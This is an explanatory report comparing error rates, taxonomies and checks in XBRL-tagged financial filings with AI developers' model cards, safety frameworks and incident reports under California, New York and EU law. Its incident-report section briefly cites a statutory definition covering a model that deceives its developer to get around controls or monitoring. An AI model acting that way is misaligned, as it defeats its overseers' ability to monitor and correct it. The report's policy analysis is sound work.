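# Machine-readable AI disclosures: what error rates, taxonomies and enforcement in XBRL financial reporting teach

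## How tagged financial reports work, and what AI developers disclose

Machine-readable disclosures are reports that software can read item by item, so nobody has to retype a figure or work out what it refers to. Since 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, has required public companies to label the items in their financial statements with tags, in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). Regulators, academics and data vendors have been counting the mistakes in those tags for almost as long.

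AI developers now publish reports on what a model can do, how they plan to keep it safe, and what happened when something went wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some of these reports compulsory. Most are prose, on a web page or in a PDF, so comparing two means reading both. Regulators who want to change that can learn from financial reporting. But few people have compared the two fields in detail, and any lesson drawn from company accounts for AI reports is an inference that may not hold.

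### One number, from the page to the tag

Suppose a company's income statement for 2025 has a row labelled "Revenue" with the figure 325 beside it. To understand that figure, a human reader needs the row label, the year at the top of the column, a note that amounts are in millions of dollars, and the company's name on the cover. The location of these details can vary between reports, which makes them hard for software to find reliably, so a tagged fact includes all of them with the value.

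| Part of the tagged fact | What a reader sees on the page | What the tag records |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The row label "Revenue" | "Revenues", an entry in the US taxonomy |
| Value | 325 | 325 |
| Scale | "In millions" above the table | 6, meaning "multiply by 10⁶" |
| Unit | A dollar sign | US dollars |
| Period | The column heading "2025" | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Company | The name on the cover | The company's SEC identification number |
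| Sign | No parentheses round the figure | Positive |

Software multiplies the value by the scale, 325 × 10⁶, and stores 325,000,000 dollars. The period can be a stretch of time, as for revenue, or a single day, as for a bank balance, and XBRL treats the two differently. A further label can narrow a fact to part of the company, such as its European division. If the filer leaves that label off, software will take the division's revenue for the whole company's.

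The correct sign for a tagged number can differ from the sign on the printed statement. Accountants print negative amounts in parentheses, and a cash-flow statement will often show 40 million dollars spent on equipment that way because the money went out. But the matching concept in the taxonomy is a payment, so the 40 million should be tagged as a positive number. A filer who copies the parentheses into the tag as a minus sign has reported that the company spent minus 40 million dollars on equipment.

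The concepts come from a taxonomy, the published dictionary of terms that filers may use. It gives each term a name and a definition, and records how terms relate, such as which ones add up to a total. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private non-profit body that writes the country's accounting rules, maintains the taxonomy for company accounts and updates it every year. XBRL also lets filers create custom tags for items the taxonomy doesn't cover. In her 2021 speech *The Lessons of Structured Data*, SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw cited the rule that a filer must create a new tag "if and only if an appropriate tag does not exist" in the standard list, and said that some filers still overuse custom tags.

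The SEC opened a voluntary XBRL programme in 2005, made tagging mandatory in 2009, and adopted rules requiring Inline XBRL in 2018, according to SEC Commissioner Allison Herren Lee's *The Promise of Structured Data* (2020). Both mandates took effect over several years, starting with the largest companies.

Inline XBRL prevents one kind of mismatch between what people read and what machines read. Before it, a company filed a report for people and a separate XBRL file for machines, so it could print 325 in one and type 352 in the other. Inline XBRL puts the tags inside the document that people read, and software takes the digits directly from the printed text. A filer can still get the scale, sign, period or choice of concept wrong without a visible mistake on the page, because ordinary readers don't see those attributes.

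### Valid, faithful and true

A tagged figure can fail in ways that call for quite different checks, and much confusion about "data quality" comes from running them together.

A disclosure is valid if it follows the format. If the tag on the figure 325 has no unit, software cannot determine whether the figure is in dollars or shares. An automatic test will catch the omission without needing any information about the company.

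A tagged report is faithful if its data match the document people read. If the tag on a revenue figure has a scale of 3 instead of 6, the data show 325,000 dollars while the page shows 325 million. The file still follows the format's rules, so to find the mistake someone has to compare the tag with the page or notice that the result is absurd.

A tagged figure is true if it matches the facts. If a company reports sales of 325 million dollars but 60 million of those sales never took place, the figures on the page and in the tag are both wrong, even though they agree and pass every automatic test.

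A tag that passes one test may fail another. For example, a filer using the older two-file system might print the wrong amount on the page but tag the correct one, which makes the tag true but unfaithful. Most XBRL research concerns validity and faithfulness because researchers can check both from the filing alone, while checking truth requires access to the company's books.

The same distinctions carry over fairly easily to AI reports, though this is an inference. A file of test results that accompanies a model card is invalid if it omits the model's version when the format requires it, and unfaithful if it gives a score of 14% when the card gives 41%. Truth is harder to define than in accounting. If the model did score 41% but had seen many of the questions during training, the score accurately records the test result but is false as a measure of the ability the test is named for. Revenue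 can mislead in a similar way, but accountants have long-standing rules about what counts as revenue.

### Three documents from AI developers

The oldest of the three is the model card, a document describing a model's uses, tests and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in a 2019 paper. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) summarised the usual contents in *AI System Disclosures* (2024): basic information, intended and foreseeable uses, performance under different conditions, a description of the training and evaluation data, and ethical caveats. "System card" at first meant an account of how several models work together in one product, but developers now commonly use the name for the long documents they publish when they release a model.

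Developers who drew on a common template still disclosed different information. NTIA compared several cards and technical reports from 2023, most of which cited the 2019 proposal. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, with 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. Its card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, the hardware or how it built the dataset. BLOOMZ, an open research model, came with a short card, a separate card for the data and a paper on the training method. These examples are now old, but NTIA's diagnosis is still useful. When a card leaves something out, a reader cannot tell whether the developer is hiding it, does not know it, or thought it irrelevant to that model. A form with a fixed list of fields makes the omission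 visible, but the reader learns the reason only if the form also asks for one.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. California's and New York's laws call it a "frontier AI framework" and define it as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Unlike a model card, which describes one model at one moment, a framework applies to a series of models, including future ones, and the developer can revise it.

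An incident report is an account, sent to an authority or published, of an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. The two state laws cover a much narrower class, the "critical safety incident". It includes loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), if death or injury results. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even without injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

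### What the law requires, and in what form

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) noted in October that three US states have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

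A large developer must publish its framework on its own website, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Some required items, such as the release date, supported languages and kinds of output, are already close to being data fields. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, all of which will naturally be prose. A developer can comply by putting all this in a model card or system card. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.law, requires them to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those same concerns allow.

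Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to an online portal for confidentially submitting these reports and large developers' periodic summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The statute specifies that the reporting mechanism cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

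New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), matches California's wording, but one small change could matter to anyone extracting data from a framework. A Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. Under the New York act, large developers must file a disclosure statement covering their identity, owners and contacts. A new state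 office had opened registration by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from a year later. Developers must keep technical documentation and supply it to the Commission's AI Office on request, give information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also report serious incidents.

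A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers who sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. Its transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, which lists items to document and marks each as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or the companies building on the model. This is closer to a shared list of fields than anything in the California or New York statutes, but it is still a form for people to fill in and read, and no taxonomy defines its entries.

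| Law | Start date | Model information | Safety framework | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Report on the developer's website; a model or system card will do | Developer's website | State portal, within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | Developer's website | State office, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model; optional template | To the AI Office, from signatories of the safety chapter | To the AI Office, for models with systemic risk |

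In both US states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Neither statute names a data format for these disclosures, although both preambles call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosure. According to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025), SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and leaves developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Both laws do forbid materially false or misleading statements about such risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. They therefore address truth. Validity and faithfulness are barely at issue, because there is no format to follow and no second, machine-readable version that could differ from the first. Tagging would make the documents comparable, but it would also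 create both problems.

New York may be able to go further without new legislation. The Act requires large developers to file their disclosure statement "in the form and the manner prescribed by the office", which looks broad enough to cover a structured file. The legal case is weaker for frameworks and incident reports, because it would rest on the office's general power to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

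### Accounting as a model, and where it stops fitting

The most sustained comparison between AI disclosure and accounting comes from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation. Its co-director, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, argued from the history of accounting in an early essay, republished as O'Reilly (2025) in *One Year Later*. After the crash of 1929, an association of accountants proposed "generally accepted accounting principles", drawn from methods that businesses had long used internally. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 then required companies selling stock to the public to register and report regularly, but left the content of the reports to the accountants. The profession refined its rules for decades, and since 1973 FASB has set them with the SEC's approval. O'Reilly wanted AI companies to begin the same way, by sharing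 the measurements they already use to run their systems, and to work towards "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles".

A year later, the project still believed in the idea but conceded that "we didn't get very far initially", because it was hard to find a standard language for such a new technology. It had shifted its focus to the logs and monitoring data that companies already collect, and to building disclosure into the technical protocols that connect AI systems. The admission is telling because a taxonomy has to supply a standard language, and the project's members were the people most committed to the analogy.

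XBRL became mandatory 36 years after FASB took over the accounting rules and 75 years after the second of the securities laws, so the tags labelled concepts that accountants had already debated and defined. An AI taxonomy written today would have to name things on which developers do not yet agree. That may be a reason to wait, but SEC Commissioner Lee took a different view of climate reporting, another immature field. She said the disclosure rules and the tagging "could develop in tandem", so that nobody would have to fit tags to old requirements afterwards. Her suggestion was a hope for rules that did not yet exist, so it shows that the order can be changed but gives little evidence of how well that works.

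A second essay from the project, the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), proposed that public companies report significant AI incidents on the SEC's Form 8-K, the notice they file within days of a major event, and describe how they manage AI in their annual report, Form 10-K. The main elements would have Inline XBRL tags. The proposal was modeled on the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents. To show the need for it, the project collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Nearly all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and computing contracts, and safety rarely came up, although the project had not yet done a full textual analysis.

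The proposal would add AI reporting to a system that already has tags, forms and an enforcer. Its weakness is that a company files this kind of 8-K only when an event matters to a reasonable investor, and an AI incident can seriously harm outsiders, or nearly do so, without affecting the company's results. The proposal would also cover only companies that report to the SEC.

Other proposals borrow smaller parts of financial regulation. NTIA suggested that the federal government could make AI disclosures easier to find, as the SEC does through EDGAR, its public database of company filings. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that states exchange confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. Both ideas concern how reports are found or shared and don't require agreement on what they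 should contain, which probably makes them easier to carry out.

Tagged accounts work mostly because of accounting rules that existed before the tags. These rules determine when a sale counts as revenue, so two companies that use the same tag have measured roughly the same thing. By contrast, two AI developers can report scores on a test with the same name after giving their models different instructions, different tools or a different number of attempts.

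Accounts also have to add up. Assets equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, and revenue minus expenses equals profit. If the company with 325 million dollars of revenue had expenses of 250 million and a profit of 75 million, software could detect the tag with the wrong scale, because 325,000 minus 250 million is not 75 million. No such equation relates a model's score in biology to its score in programming, so software has far fewer ways to detect a misplaced decimal point in a model card.

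AI disclosures also differ in how public they are. O'Reilly expected investors who read company reports to provide more oversight than a central AI auditing agency could. Investors could do this with model cards and frameworks, which are public, but they cannot use incident reports in the same way because California and New York both exempt those reports from their public-records laws.

Public companies must have their annual accounts audited, but not the tags. When the SEC moved to Inline XBRL in 2018, it declined to require any assurance, meaning an independent check, on the tagging. Audit requirements for AI developers are new and patchy. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, and an analysis for the California Assembly explained that the delay would give an AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law instead requires developers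 only to describe how they use outside assessors. An Illinois law mandates annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* when the bill passed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). In September, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other orders a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from conducting covered audits after that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

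## How often tagged filings are wrong, and how errors are counted

The SEC requires no independent check of the tags, so evidence about their accuracy comes from academics who compared filings by hand, firms that sell the data, and XBRL US. XBRL US is a consortium of accounting firms and software companies that developed the early US taxonomies and now publishes free error-checking rules. Depending on the source, errors affect about 1% of tagged facts, a third of filings, or half of filings. These figures conflict less than they seem to because the sources counted different things. Nearly all the figures concern validity and faithfulness, not truth.

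### The first filings

Jon Bartley, Al Chen and Eileen Taylor, accounting professors at North Carolina State University, studied the SEC's voluntary programme. For the first 22 US companies to submit reasonably complete annual statements in XBRL in 2006, they compared each file with the official annual report and noted differences in amounts, signs, labels and classification. In 2008 they did the same for the 11 companies that had kept filing. They wrote in the Journal of Accountancy's *Avoiding Common Errors of XBRL Implementation* (2010) that in both years almost all the companies' files contained significant errors that the later mandatory rules would not have allowed. Taylor said in NC State's *Accuracy Essential to XBRL Financial Filing Program* that one report had so many extra zeros that it turned millions into billions.

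Bartley, Chen and Taylor (2011) reported in *A comparison of XBRL filings to corporate 10-Ks* that errors fell over time, and they recommended voluntary trials before other large changes in reporting. But only 11 volunteers stayed for both years, and the software and taxonomy also improved during that time, so it is hard to say how much the companies had learned.

Tagging became mandatory for about 500 of the largest companies in June 2009. *Does it add up* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) tested the arithmetic in the first filings from 400 large companies. An XBRL filer declares which facts add up to which totals, so a program can add the parts and compare the result with the reported total. In a quarter of the filings, some totals didn't match, mostly because filers had mishandled debits and credits. Suppose a company has sales of $325 million and refunds of $25 million, which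 leaves $300 million. The taxonomy treats refunds as a positive number to subtract. If the filer enters minus $25 million, the program subtracts a negative and gets $350 million.

By 29 September 2010, an automated checker run by XBRL US had found 18,695 errors in about 3,400 filings containing more than 1.6 million tagged facts, according to the trade magazine CFO. About two-thirds were negative values for concepts that should be positive. The next most common error, about a fifth as frequent, was leaving out a required value such as total assets or earnings per share. The largest companies were then starting to tag every amount in their footnotes, which raised the number of items from about 300 to 3,000. Both XBRL US and the SEC expected errors to remain common. Inexperience presumably explained some of the errors. In *XBRL mandate*, Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng (2013) analysed the thousands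 of errors in mandatory filings as a learning curve.

### From Calcbench to the Data Quality Committee

In 2014 Calcbench, a firm that sells data drawn from XBRL filings, found wrong signs in about half of all filings and wrong scales in 8% to 12%. About 3% had mistakes in basic details such as the fiscal year or the balance-sheet date, according to the blog post *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*. A few months later the firm's co-founder, Alex Rapp, called scale errors the most common problem, as Compliance Week's *Errors persist into 2014 year end XBRL filings* (2015) reported. That contradicts the earlier figures unless Rapp was excluding sign errors or counting differently. Errors in the basic details had fallen from nearly 5% of filings to about 2%, according to a May 2015 article from FEI, an association of finance executives.

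XBRL US launched its Data Quality Committee the same year. The committee writes validation rules, which anyone can run for free, and counts how often filings break them. Around September 2020, XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* reported the committee's best-known result, that 34% of the most recent SEC filings had at least one error. The article added that many of these were minor mistakes among thousands of reported items. Some errors were more serious, and SEC Commissioner Crenshaw said in November 2021 that users had found material error rates in revenue, net income and assets (Ho, 2021, *SEC Commissioner Crenshaw Urges Companies to Improve XBRL Tagging*).

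The newest detailed error counts by rule cover the first half of 2024 and appear in XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2024), which lists the five rules that produced the most errors.

| What the rule looks for | Errors, first half of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Custom tags for basic and diluted earnings per share | 3,257 |
| Items presented wrongly in the cash-flow statement | 2,542 |
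| Concepts in the wrong relation to each other, which suggests that the filer chose a wrong one | 2,213 |
| Wrong use of concepts meant for a change in accounting standards | 1,295 |
| Totals in the main statements that don't match their parts | 1,276 |

These add up to 10,583. The committee said the five rules accounted for more than 35% of all errors, so the full set of about 140 rules at the time must have flagged at most about 30,000 errors in six months. The number of errors was still falling each year. XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2025), which covers the next meeting, in March 2025, shows that the same five rules flagged the most errors in 2024 as a whole. Foreign companies had a higher error rate than domestic ones. The committee thought foreign companies might not know about the checks, and the SEC's filing system did not yet run rules written for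 international accounting standards.

The mix of errors has changed since 2010, when wrong signs made up two-thirds of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinAuditing*, collected 4,545 of the committee's error messages for 372 companies from 2020 to 2024. Only 8% were for wrongly negative values. The largest group, at 12.5%, was for concepts in the wrong relation to each other. Filers and their software have probably got better at signs, but part of the change comes from newer rules that cover many errors the 2010 checker did not test for.

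### What British reviewers found by reading

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees accounting and audit, manually examines a small number of tagged reports in detail. Its 2022 review found their quality and usability "below the level expected", according to Board Agenda's *FRC publishes report on improving structured digital reporting* (2022).

The FRC's *Structured digital reporting* (2025) examined 25 annual reports that had already passed the filing system's automatic checks, which cover matters such as the file format. Many of the basic errors found in earlier reviews had gone, but there were still wrong signs and scales, missing mandatory tags, and concepts whose meaning did not match the accounts. One retailer had used concepts from the accounting standard for mining and oil exploration because their names resembled the ones it needed. Other companies had tagged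 figures from the parent company's own accounts as figures for the whole group.

The next review, the FRC's *Structured Digital Reporting* (2026), covered 30 reports and found most files well structured. Earnings per share remained one of the most common sources of error. Companies usually state this figure in pence, in a table where all the other figures are in thousands or millions of pounds. A filer who applies one scale to the whole table can therefore report £45 a share instead of 45 pence. Reviewers also found that some companies had apparently left real problems unfixed despite software warnings.

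The FRC doesn't calculate an error rate from these findings, and 25 or 30 reports would be a small sample for one. It puts late filings at around 10%, but its table of filing times shows that 112 of 598 reports, or 19%, arrived more than four months after the year end, which is the deadline. Some of those companies may have had longer to file, so even the rate of late filing seems to depend on how "late" is defined.

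### Kinds of error, and which ones software can find

| Kind | Example | What software can find |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Tax paid is in parentheses on the page, and the filer tags it as negative | Most cases where the concept can never be negative |
| Scale | 45 pence becomes £45 | Values that break a sum or are absurd for their concept |
| Date | The fiscal year end matches the end of the quarter | Most conflicts between dates in one filing |
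| Wrong concept | A total that includes goodwill carries the tag "Intangible assets other than goodwill" | Indirect clues only, such as an outdated concept |
| Missing tag | The filing has no value for the company's domicile | Items that every company must report |

Sign errors are the easiest to check for automatically. The committee keeps a list of concepts that should never be negative, so a program only has to look for a minus sign. It can do much less with figures that can correctly be positive or negative, such as profit or the change in working capital.

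A single figure with the wrong scale usually makes a sum fail, as in the earlier example of revenue that came out a thousand times too small. If the filer uses the wrong scale for an entire statement, every figure is off by the same factor and the sums still work, so the committee had to write a separate rule for that case. It also has a rule that flags any percentage above 1,000%, and in October 2025 it approved another for the market value of a company's publicly held shares, according to XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee October 15, 2025 Meeting Notes* (2025).

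Date errors often come from reusing last year's file without updating it, and software can check for them by comparing dates. *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, groups these errors with facts labeled for the wrong part of the company. If the European division's revenue carries the Asian division's label, the company's total doesn't change, so checking the total won't reveal the error.

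Choosing the wrong concept is probably the most serious of these mistakes, because the number is right and nothing about it looks odd. In 2010, Bartley, Chen and Taylor counted more than 50 concepts for interest income and more than 20 for cash, in a taxonomy of about 17,000. They thought users might not be able to spot a wrong choice without comparing it in detail with the original accounts. Software can detect that a concept has expired or sits in an unlikely place, and several of the committee's most frequently broken rules check for this, but someone still has to read the accounts to find out what the number represents.

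A recent experiment suggests that the easier checks are largely mechanical. For a competition, Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, wrote a program without machine learning to imitate three of the committee's rules, one about signs and two about sums. Entries had to give both the reported value and the value that the rule implied. The program got 95% of 680 test cases right and took about 1.4 seconds for a set of that size. The reference answers came from the rules, so the result is no evidence about errors that the rules don't cover.

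### What a 1.2% error rate means for a user

XBRL US's count from 2010 is old, but it is one of the few that comes with both the number of facts and the number of filings:

- Errors per fact: 18,695 ÷ 1,600,000 ≈ 1.2%
- Errors per filing: 18,695 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 5.5
- Facts per filing: 1,600,000 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 470

Analysts rarely need just one fact. If each fact has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among *n* facts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 2010 rate, that is 1 − 0.988²⁰, or about 21%, for 20 facts and about 70% for 100. A low error rate per fact can therefore still introduce errors into a large share of the analyses that use the data.

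The 1.2% rate is slightly imprecise because some of the 18,695 errors were missing values, which are not among the 1.6 million facts. Based on CFO's description, there were roughly 2,500 missing values, and without them the rate is about 1.0%.

Assuming independence is a bigger problem, because errors come in clusters. Fortune's *One step backward for corporate accountability* (2014) described a filing in which the bank Pinnacle Financial Partners had made dozens of numbers a thousand times too large. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the errors of 2010 had been in a tenth of the filings. Each bad filing would then have had about 55 errors among its 470 facts. An analyst who drew 20 facts from a bad filing would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one error, and no chance in any other filing. Averaged over all filings, the chance would have been about 9%, less than half of what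 the formula gives.

That would help someone studying a single company. An analyst who takes one fact from each of 20 companies would still have a 21% chance of at least one error, however errors cluster within filings. Errors may not be independent across companies either. In 2010 most companies left tagging to financial printers, and each printer tended to make the same mistakes for all its clients. Most of the cash-flow presentation errors that the committee counted in 2024 also came from one service provider. If that provider's clients include several firms in one industry, a comparison of those firms could be wrong throughout even if the average error rate for all filings is low.

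Errors also repeat over time because companies use one year's file as the template for the next. A wrong concept can persist for years and look like a consistent series, so averaging over more years of data from the same company won't remove the error.

### Why the counts miss errors, and why they can't be compared

An automatic count includes only the errors that someone has written a rule to detect. Data with other errors count as clean, as *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes about company databases in general. The 2010 checker, for example, did not look for needless custom tags. Arithmetic checks can also miss errors when two mistakes cancel out, when a figure is not part of any total, or when the filer has not declared that certain items should add up.

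Automated totals therefore usually understate the number of errors, but not always, because rules also raise false alarms. Campbell Pryde of XBRL US told the SEC's staff in March 2025 that testing sometimes turns up unusual cases that wrongly trigger a rule, and recommended that the SEC wait a year before adopting new rules. In October the committee amended a rule on classes of stock for this reason. Other alarms result from a real error, but not the one they seem to describe. When a filer lists a subtotal on the same level as its parts, one of the rules that Beskorovainyi imitated counts the same amount twice and reports a mismatch. Every number in the table may be correct, and the error is in how the filer arranged them.

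The measured error rate also depends on which rules are tested. In mid-2012, the blog post *Only 3 Core Financial Integrity Errors in Top 100 SEC Filings* tested only the basic structure of the accounts and found three errors among the 100 largest companies by assets. Two years later, Calcbench found wrong signs in half of all filings. Both results may well be right, since they count different kinds of error.

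Even one organisation's counts are hard to compare over time if its rules keep changing. On its results page, XBRL US warns that an increase in errors often reflects the annual reporting season or a revision to the rule. The committee approved eleven new rules in October 2025. It put eleven more out for comment in May 2026 (XBRL US, 2026) and met on 7 October to approve the next set (XBRL US, October 2026 newsletter). A falling total can also mislead. CFA Institute's *SEC Filers’ Errors in XBRL Format Dropped 64%* (2016) measured the drop only in data that the committee's first rules covered, and filers have the most reason to fix data they know someone will test.

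A count of errors is also a poor guide to harm. In *The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors*, Foshag (2025) looked at annual reports that broke the committee's rules and found no evidence that share prices absorbed information less efficiently or that some investors gained an advantage. The errors may be too minor to matter, or investors may get their numbers elsewhere. Either way, investors seem to learn very little from a label saying that a filing has "at least one error".

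### Are people any better at copying numbers?

Before XBRL, anyone who wanted accounting data in bulk bought it from a firm whose staff collected it from the filings, and many still do. The values in Compustat, the best-known such product, differ significantly from those in companies' annual reports, by amounts that vary with the item, industry and company size.

These differences can't be treated as the error rate of human copying and compared with the 1.2%, because some of them are deliberate changes by Compustat. Its publisher, quoted in *Data Differences*, says it standardises each item so that companies are comparable. If a company includes depreciation in its cost of sales and Compustat moves it to a separate line, the two figures for cost of sales will differ even though nobody has made an error. *Lost in standardization* found that the differences are larger for companies with complex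 reports, and that researchers can reach different conclusions about how companies manage their earnings depending on which source they use.

So the available comparisons don't show whether tags are more or less accurate than human copying. Tags have the advantage of letting a user trace a figure back to the page and see what the company reported. The SEC republishes filers' tagged data as *Financial Statement Data Sets* but states that it cannot vouch for the data's accuracy.

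### What an AI disclosure scheme should measure from its first day

None of the AI laws described earlier produces tagged data yet, so any advice on counting errors in it is inferred from experience with company accounts. The inference is fairly safe for the most basic measure, the total number of filings and checks that errors are compared with. The Data Quality Committee, founded in 2015, was still discussing in 2024 how to count the filings that had been checked against each rule and passed. A regulator that collects model cards as data should record from the start how many reports were due, how many arrived on time, and how often each check ran, passed and failed. Otherwise, if errors doubled in the second year, the regulator could not tell whether developers had become careless or twice as many had filed.

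Automatic checks will probably miss more errors in AI disclosures than in accounts, because test scores don't have to add up to a total. People therefore have more reason to compare the data with the document, as Bartley, Chen and Taylor did with their 22 companies. This work is manageable, because reviewers who check 300 randomly chosen fields and find no mistakes can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of fields are wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05). That calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so the fields should come from many developers and not from one long system card. The strictest duties in California and New York fall on few companies, so a regulator there could check every report in the first year, which the SEC could never do with thousands of filers.

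The record for each report should list the software and outside evaluators that produced the data. A few testing firms or a popular evaluation program could put the same mistake into several developers' reports at once, as financial printers did with XBRL filings in 2010. A regulator who knows the common source can have the mistake fixed there.

To see whether reports are improving, the regulator needs a core set of checks that stays the same from year to year. When it adds a check, it can also run that check on old reports, so that a longer list of rules doesn't look like a decline in quality. It should also count false alarms.

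The name of each measure also matters. The competition that Beskorovainyi entered published a "calculation-error rate" for every system, but at least 23 of the two joint winners' 25 calculation errors were on cases that needed no calculation beyond reversing a sign. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by publishing an "accuracy rate" for model cards that measured only whether the data matched the text, because readers would assume it meant the test results were sound. "Share of fields that match the document" is clumsier but harder to misread.

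Finally, the scheme should track what happens to an error after someone finds it. The European Central Bank already does this for the figures that banks send it. Its quarterly tables show what percentage of the required forms banks have submitted, and how many data problems are awaiting correction, awaiting explanation or already corrected (ECB, 2025). The tables leave out unusual values that a bank has explained. AI regulators will need a category for explained values, because a score that jumps from 14% to 41% between two versions of a model may be a typing error or real progress, and only the developer can say which.

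## Deciding whether to require tags when language models can read prose

When the SEC first required tags, software could not reliably read an annual report. Language models can now do so much of the time, so anyone designing AI disclosures has to decide whether tags are still worth the expense. Designers have four main options and can use different ones for different items in the same scheme.

### Four ways to publish the same information

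California and New York currently require only prose, which costs developers little and lets them explain a difficult judgement at whatever length it needs. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce, who had doubted tagging mandates since at least 2018, said in *Escaping the Data Swamp* (2023) that tagging may not be a priority for filings that officials read without software and never publish. Confidential incident reports could fit that description as long as there are few of them.

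When tags are embedded in prose, as in Inline XBRL, a user can trace any figure in a dataset back to the sentence or table it came from. The developer also chooses the tags, so it is responsible for what they mean.

A separate data file is easier to produce, but its contents can differ from the document's. A developer's testing software could probably write most of the file automatically, and a small developer could fill in a web form, which Peirce noted requires no technical expertise or outside contractor.

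Finally, developers could publish prose and let others use AI to extract data from it. This also works on documents written before anyone agreed on a list of fields, and users can repeat the extraction when they have a better model or a new question. Its drawback is that the developer never approved the data. Two readers could extract different values from the same model card, and it isn't clear who should correct the wrong one.

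### What tags cost, and who benefits

Cost estimates vary widely with what companies have to tag. Peirce quoted an estimate of $161,179 a year for a business development company, a type of investment fund, to tag its financial statements and parts of its prospectus. For a closed-end fund that tags only the prospectus items, the SEC's estimate was $8,855. She also cited a 2019 letter from Nasdaq about a survey by the stock exchange. Participants paid an average of $20,412 a quarter to meet the XBRL requirements for their quarterly reports, and only 8% believed that analysts or investors used the data.

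Such sums matter to a small company, but even $161,179 is at most about 0.03% of annual revenue for the developers with the heaviest duties under California's law. AI developers could face higher costs, though, because thousands of companies share the cost of XBRL software and specialist firms already know the taxonomy, while a handful of AI developers would have to pay for new tools themselves. With so few model cards to read, a regulator could instead have its staff type the main figures into a spreadsheet.

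Tagging has tended to get cheaper. Peirce pointed out that Inline XBRL saves companies from preparing two versions of a report, and that they might eventually stop sending the same data to different regulators on different forms. XBRL US (2025) argued similarly in a letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins, citing an XBRL-based system that the Netherlands and Australia use for reports to government. California and New York ask AI developers for much the same information, so developers could save money in the same way, but only if the two states agree on the fields.

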